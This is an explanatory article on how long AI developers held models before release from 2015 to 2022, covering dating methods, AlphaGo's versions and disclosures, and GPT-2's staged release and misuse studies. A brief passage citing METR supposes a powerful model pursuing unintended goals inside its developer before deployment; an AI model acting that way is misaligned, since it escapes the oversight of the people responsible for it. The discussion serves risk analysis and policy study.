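# How long AI models were held before release in the years before ChatGPT, from AlphaGo to DALL-E 2

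## What a release interval is and how it can be dated

A release interval is the time between the end of an AI model's training and a later point when people outside the developer learn of the model or can use it. Developers first test the model and often build a product around it, and sometimes they decide not to release it. From 2015 to 2022, before OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT, the wait at the leading developers ran from weeks to more than a year, and some systems never came out. Most of the systems discussed here came from OpenAI, in San Francisco, and DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014.

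The wait before a model's release is hard to measure because developers often don't publish the date it began, and "release" can refer to any of several dates that are months apart.

### Training, weights and access

The systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple calculating units arranged in layers and joined by connections of varying strength. Training sets those strengths, which are expressed as numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which the model works through examples and an algorithm adjusts the connections after each mistake so that the model does better. Once training stops, the weights are for practical purposes the model, so anyone with a copy and large enough computers can use it without the developer's help or knowledge.

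Developers of general-purpose models now usually train in two stages. The first, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses most of the data and computing power. The second, post-training, refines the model for particular uses and can continue after release. "Training end" here means the end of the main run, which for a language model is pre-training.

A developer can release a model by publishing its weights for download. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can undo this, since copies survive wherever people have stored them. Alternatively, the developer can keep the weights and sell or lend access to the model. Users then send requests over the internet to the developer's computers, which run the model and return only the answer. An interface that lets other programs send such requests is called an API. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, calls the general approach "arm's length"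 interaction. It appeals to cautious developers because they can restrict what users do with the model and stop them from modifying it.

A model can be released to different degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a scale from fully closed, through staged access, hosted access (a website or app), API access and downloadable weights, to fully open. The scale describes how much a developer releases. Measuring how long a model was held also requires dates, and breaking the release into separate events helps to establish them.

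### Six events and one invented model

The table lists the six events one might date, in their usual order, with round dates for an imaginary language model called Larch.

| Event | What happens | Date for Larch | Time since training end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training end | The main training run finishes | 1 May, year 1 | – |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff start using the model | 15 May, year 1 | 2 weeks |
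| Disclosure | The developer first announces that the system exists | 1 June, year 1 | 1 month |
| Gated access | Selected outsiders get in through a waitlist, a partnership or an invitation | 1 September, year 1 | 4 months |
| General access | Anyone in a supported country can sign up | 1 July, year 2 | 14 months |
| Publication of weights | Anyone can download the model | 1 May, year 3 | 24 months |

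A reader of the technology press would say that the developer held Larch for a month, a small firm that never got off the waitlist would say fourteen months, and an academic who needed the weights would say two years. All three are right, because they count to different events. A claim that a company "held a model back for six months" therefore means very little until one knows which event ends the count, and two such claims about different models may not be comparable.

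Systems do not always follow the table. A developer may skip gated access, publish the weights on the day of the announcement, or stop after disclosure. Disclosures in this period also differed in whether they gave outsiders anything to run. OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 in a blog post that came with a small version to download, while DeepMind announced the Go-playing program AlphaGo through a match result and a paper, with nothing for outsiders to run.

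Two of the events also have unclear boundaries. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it, and separates this from development, when the tool is not yet operational. This distinction is clear on paper but probably much less so inside a laboratory, where the people who test a model are often the people who will use it.

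The date of general access depends on where users live and how they connect, so a model can have more than one such date. According to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 analysis of 375 model releases, the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached users in the EU 71 days after users in the United States, while the API opened in both places at once.

### Bounding a training date that nobody published

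Of the six dates, the end of training is the one outsiders most often lack, and developers show no sign of sharing such details more freely. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they publish, including how long a model took to build and the stages of its release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that drop may reflect new questions and a different set of companies, but most companies scored in both years also received lower scores.

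Where the date is missing, one can still trap it between two others. The first is the data cutoff, the date of the newest material in the training data. A model cannot learn from a text that nobody has written yet, so training cannot have ended before the cutoff. The second is the first documented use of the finished model, which might be a dated sample of its output or a test result in a paper, or an employee's later recollection. Training must have ended by then. Two subtractions follow:

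**Longest possible interval = date of the chosen event − data cutoff**

**Shortest possible interval = date of the chosen event − first documented use of the finished model**

Suppose outsiders do not know when Larch finished training, but they know that its data run to 1 January of year 1 and that an engineer has mentioned using the finished model on 15 May. The interval from the end of training to general access on 1 July of year 2 is then between 13.5 and 18 months, a range that includes the true figure of 14 months. The interval to disclosure on 1 June of year 1 is between two weeks and five months.

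The uncertainty is four and a half months in both cases, because it depends only on the gap between the data cutoff and the first documented use. That is tolerable for a wait of over a year, but when the wait is only a few weeks, the uncertainty is longer than the wait itself. If no internal use is on record, the best substitute is usually the disclosure itself. The shortest possible interval from training end to disclosure is then zero, which is uninformative.

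The second formula specifies the "finished" model because staff often try out a model while it is still training. Mistaking such a trial for use of the final version dates the end of training too early. If an engineer tried a half-trained Larch on 1 March and a historian mistook it for the finished model, the "shortest possible" wait until general access would be 16 months, two months longer than the real one. This is a real risk with the early record. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, reports that OpenAI staff experimented with GPT-2 during its development and grew more concerned as it became more capable during training.

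Counting from the data cutoff, by contrast, usually makes the upper estimate of the interval too long. Developers still have to collect and clean the data and then train on them, so training usually ends well after the cutoff. If the developer froze the data before starting the run and has published its length, one can also subtract that length. A two-month run would lower Larch's upper figure for general access from 18 months to 16. The correction is larger for recent models than for old ones, as Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

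A training cutoff inferred from what a model appears to know can be misleading. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured how well language models predict successive monthly versions of the same Wikipedia articles, reasoning that a model should do best on the version it learned from. For the RedPajama models, the best match was from 2019, although the developers had included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. The main reason is that web archives are full of old copies of pages. Inferring the cutoff this way would set it about four years too early. The resulting upper bound on the release interval would still be valid, but too loose to be useful.

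*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,713 questions about news events to look for the date after which a model's answers abruptly get worse. It put that date at September 2023 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose declared cutoff was July 2024. Asking a model for its cutoff is no better, since Grok-4 gave November 2023 when its maker, xAI, had declared November 2024. A developer's statement about its own data, where one exists, is the better guide for the first formula.

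Pęzik and colleagues also found several models with two breaks, perhaps because the developers had added newer material in a later stage of training. This can make the bound false, whereas the other errors only loosen it. If the developers added the newest texts after the main run, that run may have ended before the "cutoff", and the first formula then gives too short a maximum. The formula should use the cutoff of the data for the main run.

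Using a release date as evidence that training had ended has a similar weakness. Pęzik and colleagues treat it as a firm latest date for the end of training only for models with published weights, because a developer can replace a model behind an API without announcing it. Evidence about the current version may therefore be of little use for dating the version first released.

### Why the interval matters

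Some delay is ordinary. Epoch AI mentions in passing, in an analysis of how long AI chips stay in use, that developers often announce a model only weeks or months after they finish training it. It gives no distribution of these delays, and the remark covers only the time between the end of training and the announcement. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, likewise describes weeks or months of internal testing and revision as normal before a possible release. It gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement in 2026.

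During the interval, everyone outside the company judges the state of AI by weaker systems than the ones that exist. Kwon and Casper point out that a public product generates information through user reports, outside research and press coverage, whether or not its maker wants it to, while a model in internal use generates none of this. They argue that governments cannot reliably tell which internal systems exist or what they can do. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the problem to grow because the most advanced systems will always exist first inside the companies that build them. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that a large gap between public and internal models makes AI more likely to advance faster than society can understand it and react.

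The other concern is that a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. The evaluation group METR argued in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that possessing a powerful AI model is already hazardous, so testing it just before release is too late. Cars and toys are different because the main danger is to the customer, so it makes sense to treat public release as the start of risk. With a powerful AI model, outsiders may steal the weights, employees may secretly misuse it, and the model itself may pursue unintended goals while working inside the company or even during training.

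METR points out that a company can end internal use of a model, or take it off its API, and the risks from that use stop, but training is harder to reverse. Once the weights exist, someone can steal them for as long as the company keeps them, even if nobody ever runs the model. This is a reason to measure the release interval from the end of training rather than from the first internal use. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though a successful thief would have good reason to keep it secret.

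None of this shows that a short interval is better than a long one. Developers spend part of the time looking for faults, and METR itself accepts that testing before release prevents many harms and that secrecy offers some protection against theft. The value of a longer interval depends largely on how the company uses the time and whether outsiders can check this. Maheshwari and colleagues note that California, New York and the EU now expect frontier developers to report on the risks of internal use. No such rules existed between 2015 and 2022.

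METR was also writing about models that might automate AI research or help build biological weapons, which would be far stronger than the systems from those years. Someone who stole AlphaGo would have obtained only an extremely good Go program. But the gap in public knowledge already existed. Until DeepMind disclosed AlphaGo, anyone outside the company who estimated how well computers could play Go was basing that estimate on weaker programs.

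## AlphaGo and its successors, 2015 to 2019

DeepMind had AlphaGo for at least 114 days before the public learned what it could do. Fan Hui, then the European Go champion, played his first official game against the program in DeepMind's London office on 5 October 2015, and by 9 October he had lost all five games. DeepMind kept the result private until 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published a paper on AlphaGo. Six weeks later, AlphaGo began a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and won four games to one.

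In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. The game has far too many possible positions for a program to search them all, so AlphaGo combined search with two neural networks, a "policy network" that proposed moves and a "value network" that estimated who would win. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, explained in *AlphaGo* (2016) that the program first learned to predict human experts' moves from 30 million examples and then improved by trial and error in games against itself. Before playing Fan, it had won 499 of 500 games against other leading Go programs.

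The figure of 114 days is a minimum, counted from the first game (counting from the last gives 110), because the version Fan faced must have finished training by then. A maximum is harder to find, since a data cutoff is little help in dating a program that goes on to generate its own training games. David Silver, who led the research, recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*David Silver*, 2020) that the match came "not so many months" after DeepMind decided to enlarge the project, so the version Fan played was probably quite new.

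### How a journal set the wait

*Nature* received the AlphaGo manuscript on 11 November 2015 and accepted it on 5 January 2016, according to the dates printed on the paper. Of the 110 days between the last game and publication, 33 passed before DeepMind submitted the paper, 55 went to review and revision, and 22 passed between acceptance and publication.

In peer review, the journal's editor sends a manuscript to outside experts, who may ask for more evidence, and the authors revise it. Once the paper is accepted, the journal edits it and places it under embargo. *Nature* gives journalists advance copies on condition that they publish nothing before a set hour, and it expects authors not to seek press coverage before then. The AlphaGo paper, the news of Fan's defeat and the announcement of the Lee Sedol match all came out together.

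Still, DeepMind could have announced AlphaGo before January. *Nature* lets authors post a preprint, a version of the paper put online before review is complete, and DeepMind did this with later Go programs. It chose to announce AlphaGo through the journal, whose timetable then largely determined the date. DeepMind may well have wanted experts to check such a large claim first, and it may also have wanted the publicity.

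DeepMind also could not have known in advance how long review would take. *Nature* published the AlphaGo paper 77 days after receiving it, and the paper on AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, after 194 days. The 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took 65 days.

### What changed before the Lee Sedol match

By the time the public could read about the October program, DeepMind was preparing a stronger one. The AlphaGo Zero paper, published in October 2017, explained how the version that played Lee differed. Its networks were larger and had trained for longer. Its value network had learned from games played by the whole program, including search, while the earlier one had learned from games played by the policy network alone. DeepMind had repeated that step several times, so that better play produced better training games. It had also moved the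 program from 176 graphics processors to 48 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which let it evaluate positions faster.

The same paper rates the October version at 3,144 and the March version at 3,739 on the Elo scale, which chess and Go players use to compare strength. On this scale the gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other:

**Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))**

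A gap of 595 points means the March version should have won about 97 games in 100 against the version in the *Nature* paper.

Lee could judge AlphaGo only by its older games. AFP's *Game over?* (2016), published on the day of the announcement, quotes him as saying he had heard that the program was "surprisingly strong and getting stronger", but was confident that he could win "at least this time". After the October games came out, Lee put AlphaGo at the top of the amateur level and thought he could give it a head start of one or two stones. The delay cannot explain all of his misjudgement, because other professionals rated the same games higher, but the play he assessed was five months old when the match began in Seoul.

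DeepMind had better information. Silver told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the team had timed its challenge by estimating, from its own rate of progress, when AlphaGo would pass the world champion. The team also knew of a serious weakness that outsiders learned about only by watching the match. In about one game in five, the program developed a gap in its understanding of the position that could last for tens of moves, which the researchers called a "delusion". Silver predicted a 4–1 result on that basis. In the fourth game, AlphaGo failed to foresee a sequence of moves, then developed such a delusion and lost to Lee.

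### Sixty anonymous games

On 29 December 2016 an unknown player with the account name "Magister", later "Master", started beating professionals on the Go server Tygem. The player moved to a second server, FoxGo, on 1 January and by 4 January had won 60 games without a loss, including three against Ke Jie of China, the world's top-ranked player. Many people suspected a computer, since the player hardly rested between games. DeepMind confirmed that day that it was a new version of AlphaGo, which someone had privately told Ke Jie beforehand.

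Dozens of Go professionals played against Master before DeepMind disclosed the system six days after the first game, but they could not use it themselves. How long Master had existed before then is not on record.

A full technical account took much longer than the first announcement. DeepMind first described Master's design in the AlphaGo Zero paper, about nine and a half months after the online games. A description of the version that had beaten Lee took 19 months. Until then, spectators knew both programs' results but had to guess how they worked and how much of the improvement came from better methods.

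Master has a rating of 4,858 in the paper, more than 1,100 points above the version that beat Lee, and it ran on four TPUs instead of 48. DeepMind also described Master as three stones stronger, meaning that the older version would need a three-stone head start for an even game. It cautioned that this advantage over another program did not carry over to games with top human players. The same caution applies to the ratings, because strong versions of AlphaGo mostly played each other.

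The secrecy also let DeepMind see the results before deciding whether to announce them, as it had with the Fan Hui match. If Master had lost a third of its games, DeepMind might have gone back to work and said nothing for months. Because developers that test in private can wait for a better result, the intervals on record are mostly those of systems that succeeded.

### AlphaGo Zero and the Ke Jie match

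AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. Its single network initially played random moves. In each round of training, the program combined this network with a search, which found better moves than the network alone. It then adjusted the network to predict the moves from the search and the winner of the game, and used the improved network in the next round. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, reported two training runs. After three days, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. In the other run, the program trained for 40 days and beat Master 89 games to 11.

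| Version | Elo rating | Playing hardware | First dated games | Technical description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 176 graphics processors | October 2015 | January 2016 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | March 2016 | October 2017 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | December 2016 | October 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | Not published | October 2017 |

*Nature* received the AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, on 7 April 2017, accepted it on 13 September and published it on 18 October. David Silver gave the same submission date on Reddit that month. On 10 April, three days after submitting the paper, DeepMind announced in *Exploring the mysteries of Go with AlphaGo and China's top players* (Hassabis and Fan, 2017) that AlphaGo would play Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China. It promised that the match would push AlphaGo to its limits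 and perhaps beyond. Ke Jie lost all three games to Master, a version of AlphaGo, on 23, 25 and 27 May.

So when the match began, the journal had already had a paper on a new kind of AlphaGo for more than six weeks. On the last day, Hassabis and Silver (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo's next move* that DeepMind planned to publish "one final academic paper" later in the year, on improvements in efficiency and generality. This was almost certainly the AlphaGo Zero paper. They did not mention that a version had learned Go without human games.

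The dates don't establish whether Ke Jie played a superseded program. That depends on which of the two runs was in the April manuscript, and the published paper gives only the date of submission, without separating the original results from later additions. The three-day version was weaker than Master, so that run alone would not have superseded it. AlphaZero, a later program rated about 4,430, won 60 of 100 games against the three-day version. By the Elo formula, this implies that the three-day version had a rating of about 4,360 and an expected score of about 5% against Master.

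If the April manuscript contained only the short run, Master may still have been DeepMind's best player in May. If it contained the long run, Ke Jie lost to a program that would have lost about nine games in ten to a newer one. The dates don't settle the question. The long run, which took 40 days, could have finished by the submission date of 7 April if it started by 26 February, which is possible. If it started on the day of submission, it would have ended on 17 May, six days before the first game. DeepMind may also have started it only in the summer, after reviewers had commented on the paper.

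The 40-day training run was presumably complete when *Nature* accepted the paper, so DeepMind had the resulting program for at least 35 days before disclosing it. If the first submission already included that program, the minimum is 194 days. The program learned only from its own games, so it has no data cutoff that could set a useful upper limit.

The evidence that DeepMind had already surpassed the system it had shown publicly is much stronger for January 2016 than for May 2017. The first *Nature* paper described a program from October 2015, and within six weeks of publication DeepMind fielded one rated nearly 600 Elo points higher.

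DeepMind kept quiet about AlphaGo Zero for six months while the paper was in review, and during that time other researchers were working on the same idea. Thomas Anthony said in the Reddit discussion that he and his colleagues had been working on "almost the same algorithm", which they called Expert Iteration, and had already posted a preprint. Silver agreed that Expert Iteration was quite similar to part of DeepMind's method, but said he didn't believe the preprint had been out when DeepMind submitted its paper.

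### Preprints and a private StarCraft match

DeepMind released AlphaZero differently, posting a preprint before the peer-reviewed paper. AlphaZero applied AlphaGo Zero's approach to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, as well as Go. The preprint appeared on 5 December 2017, 48 days after the AlphaGo Zero paper, and *Science* published the reviewed version a year and two days later, on 7 December 2018. MuZero, which learned to play without being given the rules, also appeared first as a preprint, on 19 November 2019. *Nature* published the reviewed version 400 days later, on 23 December 2020.

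Dating these two systems by their journal papers would add more than a year to the wait for disclosure. The journal date is the right one for AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero because they had no preprints. DeepMind was able to publish the later two systems in a leading journal after making the results public, so peer review did not necessarily require it to keep the earlier programs secret.

The system a paper describes can also change during review. The AlphaZero preprint reports a 34-hour training run for Go, while the version in *Science* reports a 13-day run. DeepMind may have made a similar change with AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, though nothing on record confirms it.

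The next program, AlphaStar, played StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time without seeing the whole map. In October 2017, Julian Schrittwieser of DeepMind wrote on Reddit that this work was in its "very early days". In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each in private matches. Komincz played on 19 December, and DeepMind showed the games 36 days later, on 24 January 2019.

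DeepMind probably needed those five weeks to prepare the AlphaStar broadcast and its written account. It was not waiting for a journal, since the *Nature* paper came out only in October 2019. Five weeks may be close to how long it normally takes to prepare an announcement when there is no review to wait for.

The broadcast also included one live game, which Komincz won. He faced a new version that had trained for only a week and had to move its view around the map much as a human player does, whereas the December version could see everything visible to its side at once. The new version did worse than the older one, which shows that the latest version of a system is not always the strongest.

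### Release without a program

DeepMind disclosed AlphaGo but never published its weights or code or offered an API, so the period from the end of training to general access has no end date. The same is true of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and AlphaStar. Writers who say that DeepMind "released" AlphaGo in 2016 can only mean that it announced the program and explained the method.

DeepMind gave the public game records and a description of AlphaGo good enough to build from. At the end of the Wuzhen event it began publishing 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, ten a day. Hassabis and Silver hoped that other developers would use the coming paper to make strong Go programs. They also promised a teaching tool, which appeared in December 2017. It gave Master's estimates of the chances of winning after some 6,000 opening sequences, which DeepMind had taken from 230,000 human games. The tool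 was the nearest players ever got to having access to AlphaGo, but they could look up only positions that DeepMind had already analysed.

An exchange on Reddit shows how little access outsiders had to AlphaGo. Three amateurs asked whether it could solve a famous Go problem, number 120 in an old Japanese collection. They had studied the problem for a long time and believed that every published solution was wrong. Silver replied that DeepMind had just asked Fan Hui, who by then worked with the team, and that Fan thought AlphaGo could solve it. Another user said the better question was whether DeepMind would run the position and report the answer. The amateurs could have tried it themselves if they had had API access or a copy of the weights.

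By this time DeepMind had retired AlphaGo and moved its staff and hardware to other projects, so it had no obvious competitive reason to keep the program private. When a user asked about publishing it, Silver answered that the code was "prohibitively intricate". That is a believable reason for withholding the code, much of which probably depended on Google's internal software. It is less convincing for the weights of AlphaGo Zero, because the paper described the network in enough detail for others to write a program that used them. One group of programmers was about to do nearly that. Silver's stated reason was practical, and he did not mention misuse.

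### How long it took others to catch up

If a developer doesn't release a program, the most useful measure of how long the public went without it is the time until someone else builds a version. For AlphaGo Zero, that time depends on whether the count ends with the code or with a program that played well.

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, published Leela Zero on 25 October 2017, one week after the AlphaGo Zero paper. The program followed DeepMind's method, and anyone could download and modify it. But at first it could barely play, because it had no trained network. Volunteers ran self-play games on their own computers, and the weights improved over the following months. A commenter on Reddit had predicted this difficulty, saying that developers of Go programs found the published algorithms easy enough to write but could not match DeepMind's training. Schrittwieser replied that the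 algorithm still mattered more, noting that AlphaGo Zero had trained much more efficiently than its predecessors.

Facebook had the computers to train ELF OpenGo, another program modeled on AlphaGo Zero, using about 2,000 graphics processors. It published the code and weights on 2 May 2018. The program had won all 14 games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and it beat the then-current version of Leela Zero in nearly every game. Leela Zero users soon converted the weights file and ran it in their own program, which suggests that they could have done the same with DeepMind's weights.

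The replication time for AlphaGo Zero was one week for working code and 196 days for a program that could beat top professionals. DeepMind's paper had spent almost as long, 194 days, at *Nature*. If DeepMind had posted a preprint in April 2017, a group with Facebook's resources that started at once might have had a comparable program by late that year.

Go players who wanted a program like AlphaGo on their own computers had to wait longer, until ELF OpenGo was released two years and seven months after AlphaGo's first game against Fan Hui.

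## GPT-2: a year inside OpenAI and nine months of staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published the full model only on 5 November, 264 days later. It released three smaller versions first, starting on the day of the announcement, and watched what people did with them. DeepMind had given a practical reason for keeping AlphaGo's code private, but OpenAI said it was holding GPT-2 back because people might misuse it. No other prominent AI developer was publicly making that argument at the time. Commentators were still bringing up GPT-2 in 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

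GPT-2 is a language model that estimates which word is likely to come next in a piece of text. It can continue the text for a page or more by adding a likely word and repeating the step. OpenAI trained it on about eight million web pages, collected from links that Reddit users had posted and others had voted for. In the best-known sample, OpenAI supplied two sentences about scientists discovering English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued them as a news story about a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's blog post announcing the model, estimates that about half of its samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit. The post also reports that GPT-2 did worse on technical subjects and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

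### How long OpenAI had the model

OpenAI never published the date on which GPT-2 finished training, but the training data puts an upper limit on the wait. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues that accompanied the announcement, describes a collection of web pages with no links from after December 2017. If the collection runs to the end of that month, at most 410 days, or about thirteen and a half months, passed between the end of training and disclosure.

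The shortest possible interval for GPT-2 depends on one person's memory. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron in his thesis, recalled that staff were "playing around with it internally" during 2018. People told Cameron not to release the model before the US midterm elections on 6 November, 100 days before the announcement. Around December or January, while using GPT-2 on a laptop in an airport to write fake news about Theresa May and Miley Cyrus, Cameron noticed that it had become much better. Cameron posted samples for colleagues without selecting the best, and their worries grew.

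If the airport samples came from the finished model, it existed at least 14 days before the announcement, counting cautiously from January 31. Counting from December 1 gives almost eleven weeks. The minimum would be 100 days if counted from the advice about the midterms, but that advice probably concerned an earlier version, since the improvement Cameron remembered came afterwards.

Even the two weeks are uncertain. Radford and colleagues noted that their models were still getting better at predicting unseen text with more training, so a run had no natural end. The researchers may have continued training while Cameron tried a copy from partway through. OpenAI also trained four models of different sizes, so someone who remembers using "GPT-2" in the summer of 2018 may have used a small one.

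Two details suggest that training finished late. First, the second-smallest model was the same size as the largest version of BERT, a language model Google published in October 2018. If OpenAI chose that size to allow a comparison, it trained at least this model in the last four months before the announcement. The match may be accidental, though, because the four sizes increase in roughly even steps. Second, the full model may not have taken long to train. Connor Leahy, a student who later tried to copy it, wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he had trained his version for about a week, on a machine more powerful than OpenAI's. His copy was worse than the original, so OpenAI probably needed longer, but a run of several weeks would still have fitted between the midterms and the new year.

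OpenAI staff therefore had some version of GPT-2 for much of 2018, but they may well have had the finished model for only a few weeks or months before the public heard of it. The "year inside OpenAI" is the length of the project. OpenAI published the full model's weights at least 278 days after training ended, if the airport samples came from the finished model, and at most 674 days after. That interval is longer than the wait before the public heard of the model and, in proportion, less uncertain.

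### Why OpenAI held the largest model back

In early 2018, academics and OpenAI staff published a report on the malicious use of AI, in which they asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold their findings. Soon afterwards, OpenAI adopted a charter in which it said it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. GPT-2 was the first model it applied this idea to. In the announcement, OpenAI listed possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. Another interviewee told Shevlane that people had also been thinking about misinformation on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 elections.

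Cameron said that, besides the concern about misuse, the decision was "a symbolic thing", a chance to depart from the default of publishing everything. The argument was that AI would keep improving quickly and that researchers would need habits of caution within about five years. Waiting until a model was clearly dangerous would leave too little time to practise them. Cameron expected the first attempt to look like a joke and be badly received.

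This makes the decision easier to defend, because a developer that wants to set a precedent can reasonably do so with a model that is only possibly dangerous, when a mistake would do little harm. It also makes the warning harder to assess, because such a developer has a reason to describe a doubtful case as risky. OpenAI was fairly open about this, calling the decision an experiment and saying it was not sure the decision was right.

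On 29 January 2019, 16 days before the GPT-2 announcement, Google researchers published a blog post about a related system, Transformer-XL, and mentioned generating realistic long articles as an exciting possible application. Cameron and others at OpenAI read it and concluded that Google would soon have a similar text generator and would release it in the usual way. They wanted to announce first to frame the discussion. A cautious release would also have been pointless once someone else had published an equivalent model.

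OpenAI therefore probably announced GPT-2 sooner because it feared Google, then withheld the weights for longer because it feared misuse. Nothing on record shows that OpenAI delayed the announcement because of the midterms, and it may not have had a finished model by then.

### Four releases

In February OpenAI published the smallest of the four models and held back the other three, the training code and the data. It said it would discuss the strategy again in six months, but did not say it would release the larger models. Early in May it published the second model and updated the post to introduce the term "staged release", meaning the gradual release of a family of models so that people have time to study each one before the next comes out.

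| Size (number of weights) | Size as first announced | Weights published | Time since disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 117 million | 14 February 2019 | None |
| 355 million | 345 million | Early May 2019 | About 11 weeks |
| 774 million | 762 million | 20 August 2019 | 187 days |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 | 264 days |

The two columns of sizes refer to the same models. OpenAI first gave the lower figures and later corrected them, so the "345M" model in articles from early 2019 is the "355M" model in later ones.

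Larger versions of GPT-2 write more coherently, so OpenAI expected them to be more useful to propagandists. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the process, explains that the company used what it learned from the smaller models to decide about the larger ones. This works if misuse grows gradually with size, but less well if propagandists find a text generator worth using only above a certain quality. In that case, a few months with little misuse of a weak model are little evidence about a strong one.

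OpenAI did not set a threshold for release in advance, but made a series of judgements over the nine months. In May it listed what it had considered, including how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how soon others might publish something similar, evidence of real-world use, and demand from people with good purposes. It released the 355M model partly because it thought many others could already train one as good. Solaiman and colleagues later wrote that weighing harms against benefits before publication had been difficult and that the field urgently needed a principled way to do it.

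In May, OpenAI began sharing the two largest versions with research partners, who either received the weights or drew samples through a secure interface. The first partners gained access to the full model about 11 weeks after OpenAI disclosed it, and everyone else waited another six months.

### "So it's dangerous now"

The announcement irritated many AI researchers. One pointed out on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record by only 0.8 on a standard test of how well a model predicts words in Wikipedia articles, and added mockingly, "So it's dangerous now." Another wrote that the work was in the mainstream of the field, so OpenAI had no reason to treat its model as special.

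The tweet was accurate but selective. GPT-2 scored 17.48 on that test against a previous best of 18.3 (lower is better). On another test, which asks for the last word of a long passage, it lowered the best score from 99.8 to 8.6. Radford and colleagues reported records on seven of the eight collections of text they tried, without training the model specifically for them. But OpenAI was worried about convincing fake news stories, and none of these tests measures how convincing a story is. To judge that, outsiders had a small model and some samples that OpenAI had selected.

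They therefore had no good way to tell a sincere warning from publicity. Shevlane argues that this problem is hard to avoid in a field where researchers compete for credit. A laboratory that calls its model newly dangerous is also claiming a breakthrough, and researchers were already annoyed that companies got more than their share of attention. Letting journalists try GPT-2 before most scientists could made matters worse.

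The more serious complaint was that researchers needed access to the model. Rowan Zellers, who led a rival project at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, told Shevlane that the biggest danger lay in not releasing it, because researchers would be unable to study it and would have no defence ready when somebody with bad intentions built one. Others said that a model like GPT-2 has too many quirks for one laboratory to find, and that the usual way to find them is to let everybody try. A doctoral student who made this argument to Shevlane acknowledged that by the time open study shows a model is dangerous, everyone already has it.

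OpenAI's policy staff answered that machine learning researchers were not the right experts for many of the questions. They could help detect synthetic text but knew little about how a government or a militia might use it. OpenAI therefore recruited four partner groups, including social scientists, under strict terms. Partners could use the model only for approved research, had to report every four weeks and had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. The terms limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

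### What the partners learned

The most informative studies were by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain. They gave GPT-2 the opening of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, had it write the rest, and asked people whether the result was credible. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for the real article.

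Those 72% had read texts that a person selected from many generated versions, as a propagandist with a little time might do, so the experiment measured GPT-2's output after human selection rather than its typical output. For one comparison of model sizes, the researchers took the three or four most readable texts out of every 20. Solaiman and colleagues report that readers found the stories chosen this way credible about 66% of the time for the 355M model and about 75% of the time for the two larger models, a rate statistically similar to the real article's.

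The follow-up no longer used a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the answers into a score from 1 to 10.

| Model | Mean credibility, no human selection |
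|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The difference between the first and second models was statistically significant, but the difference between the second and third was not. Of the largest model's 200 readers, 19 gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model. Many readers complained that they could not follow the logic, and one noticed that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some called their story fake news, but none of them suggested that a machine had written it.

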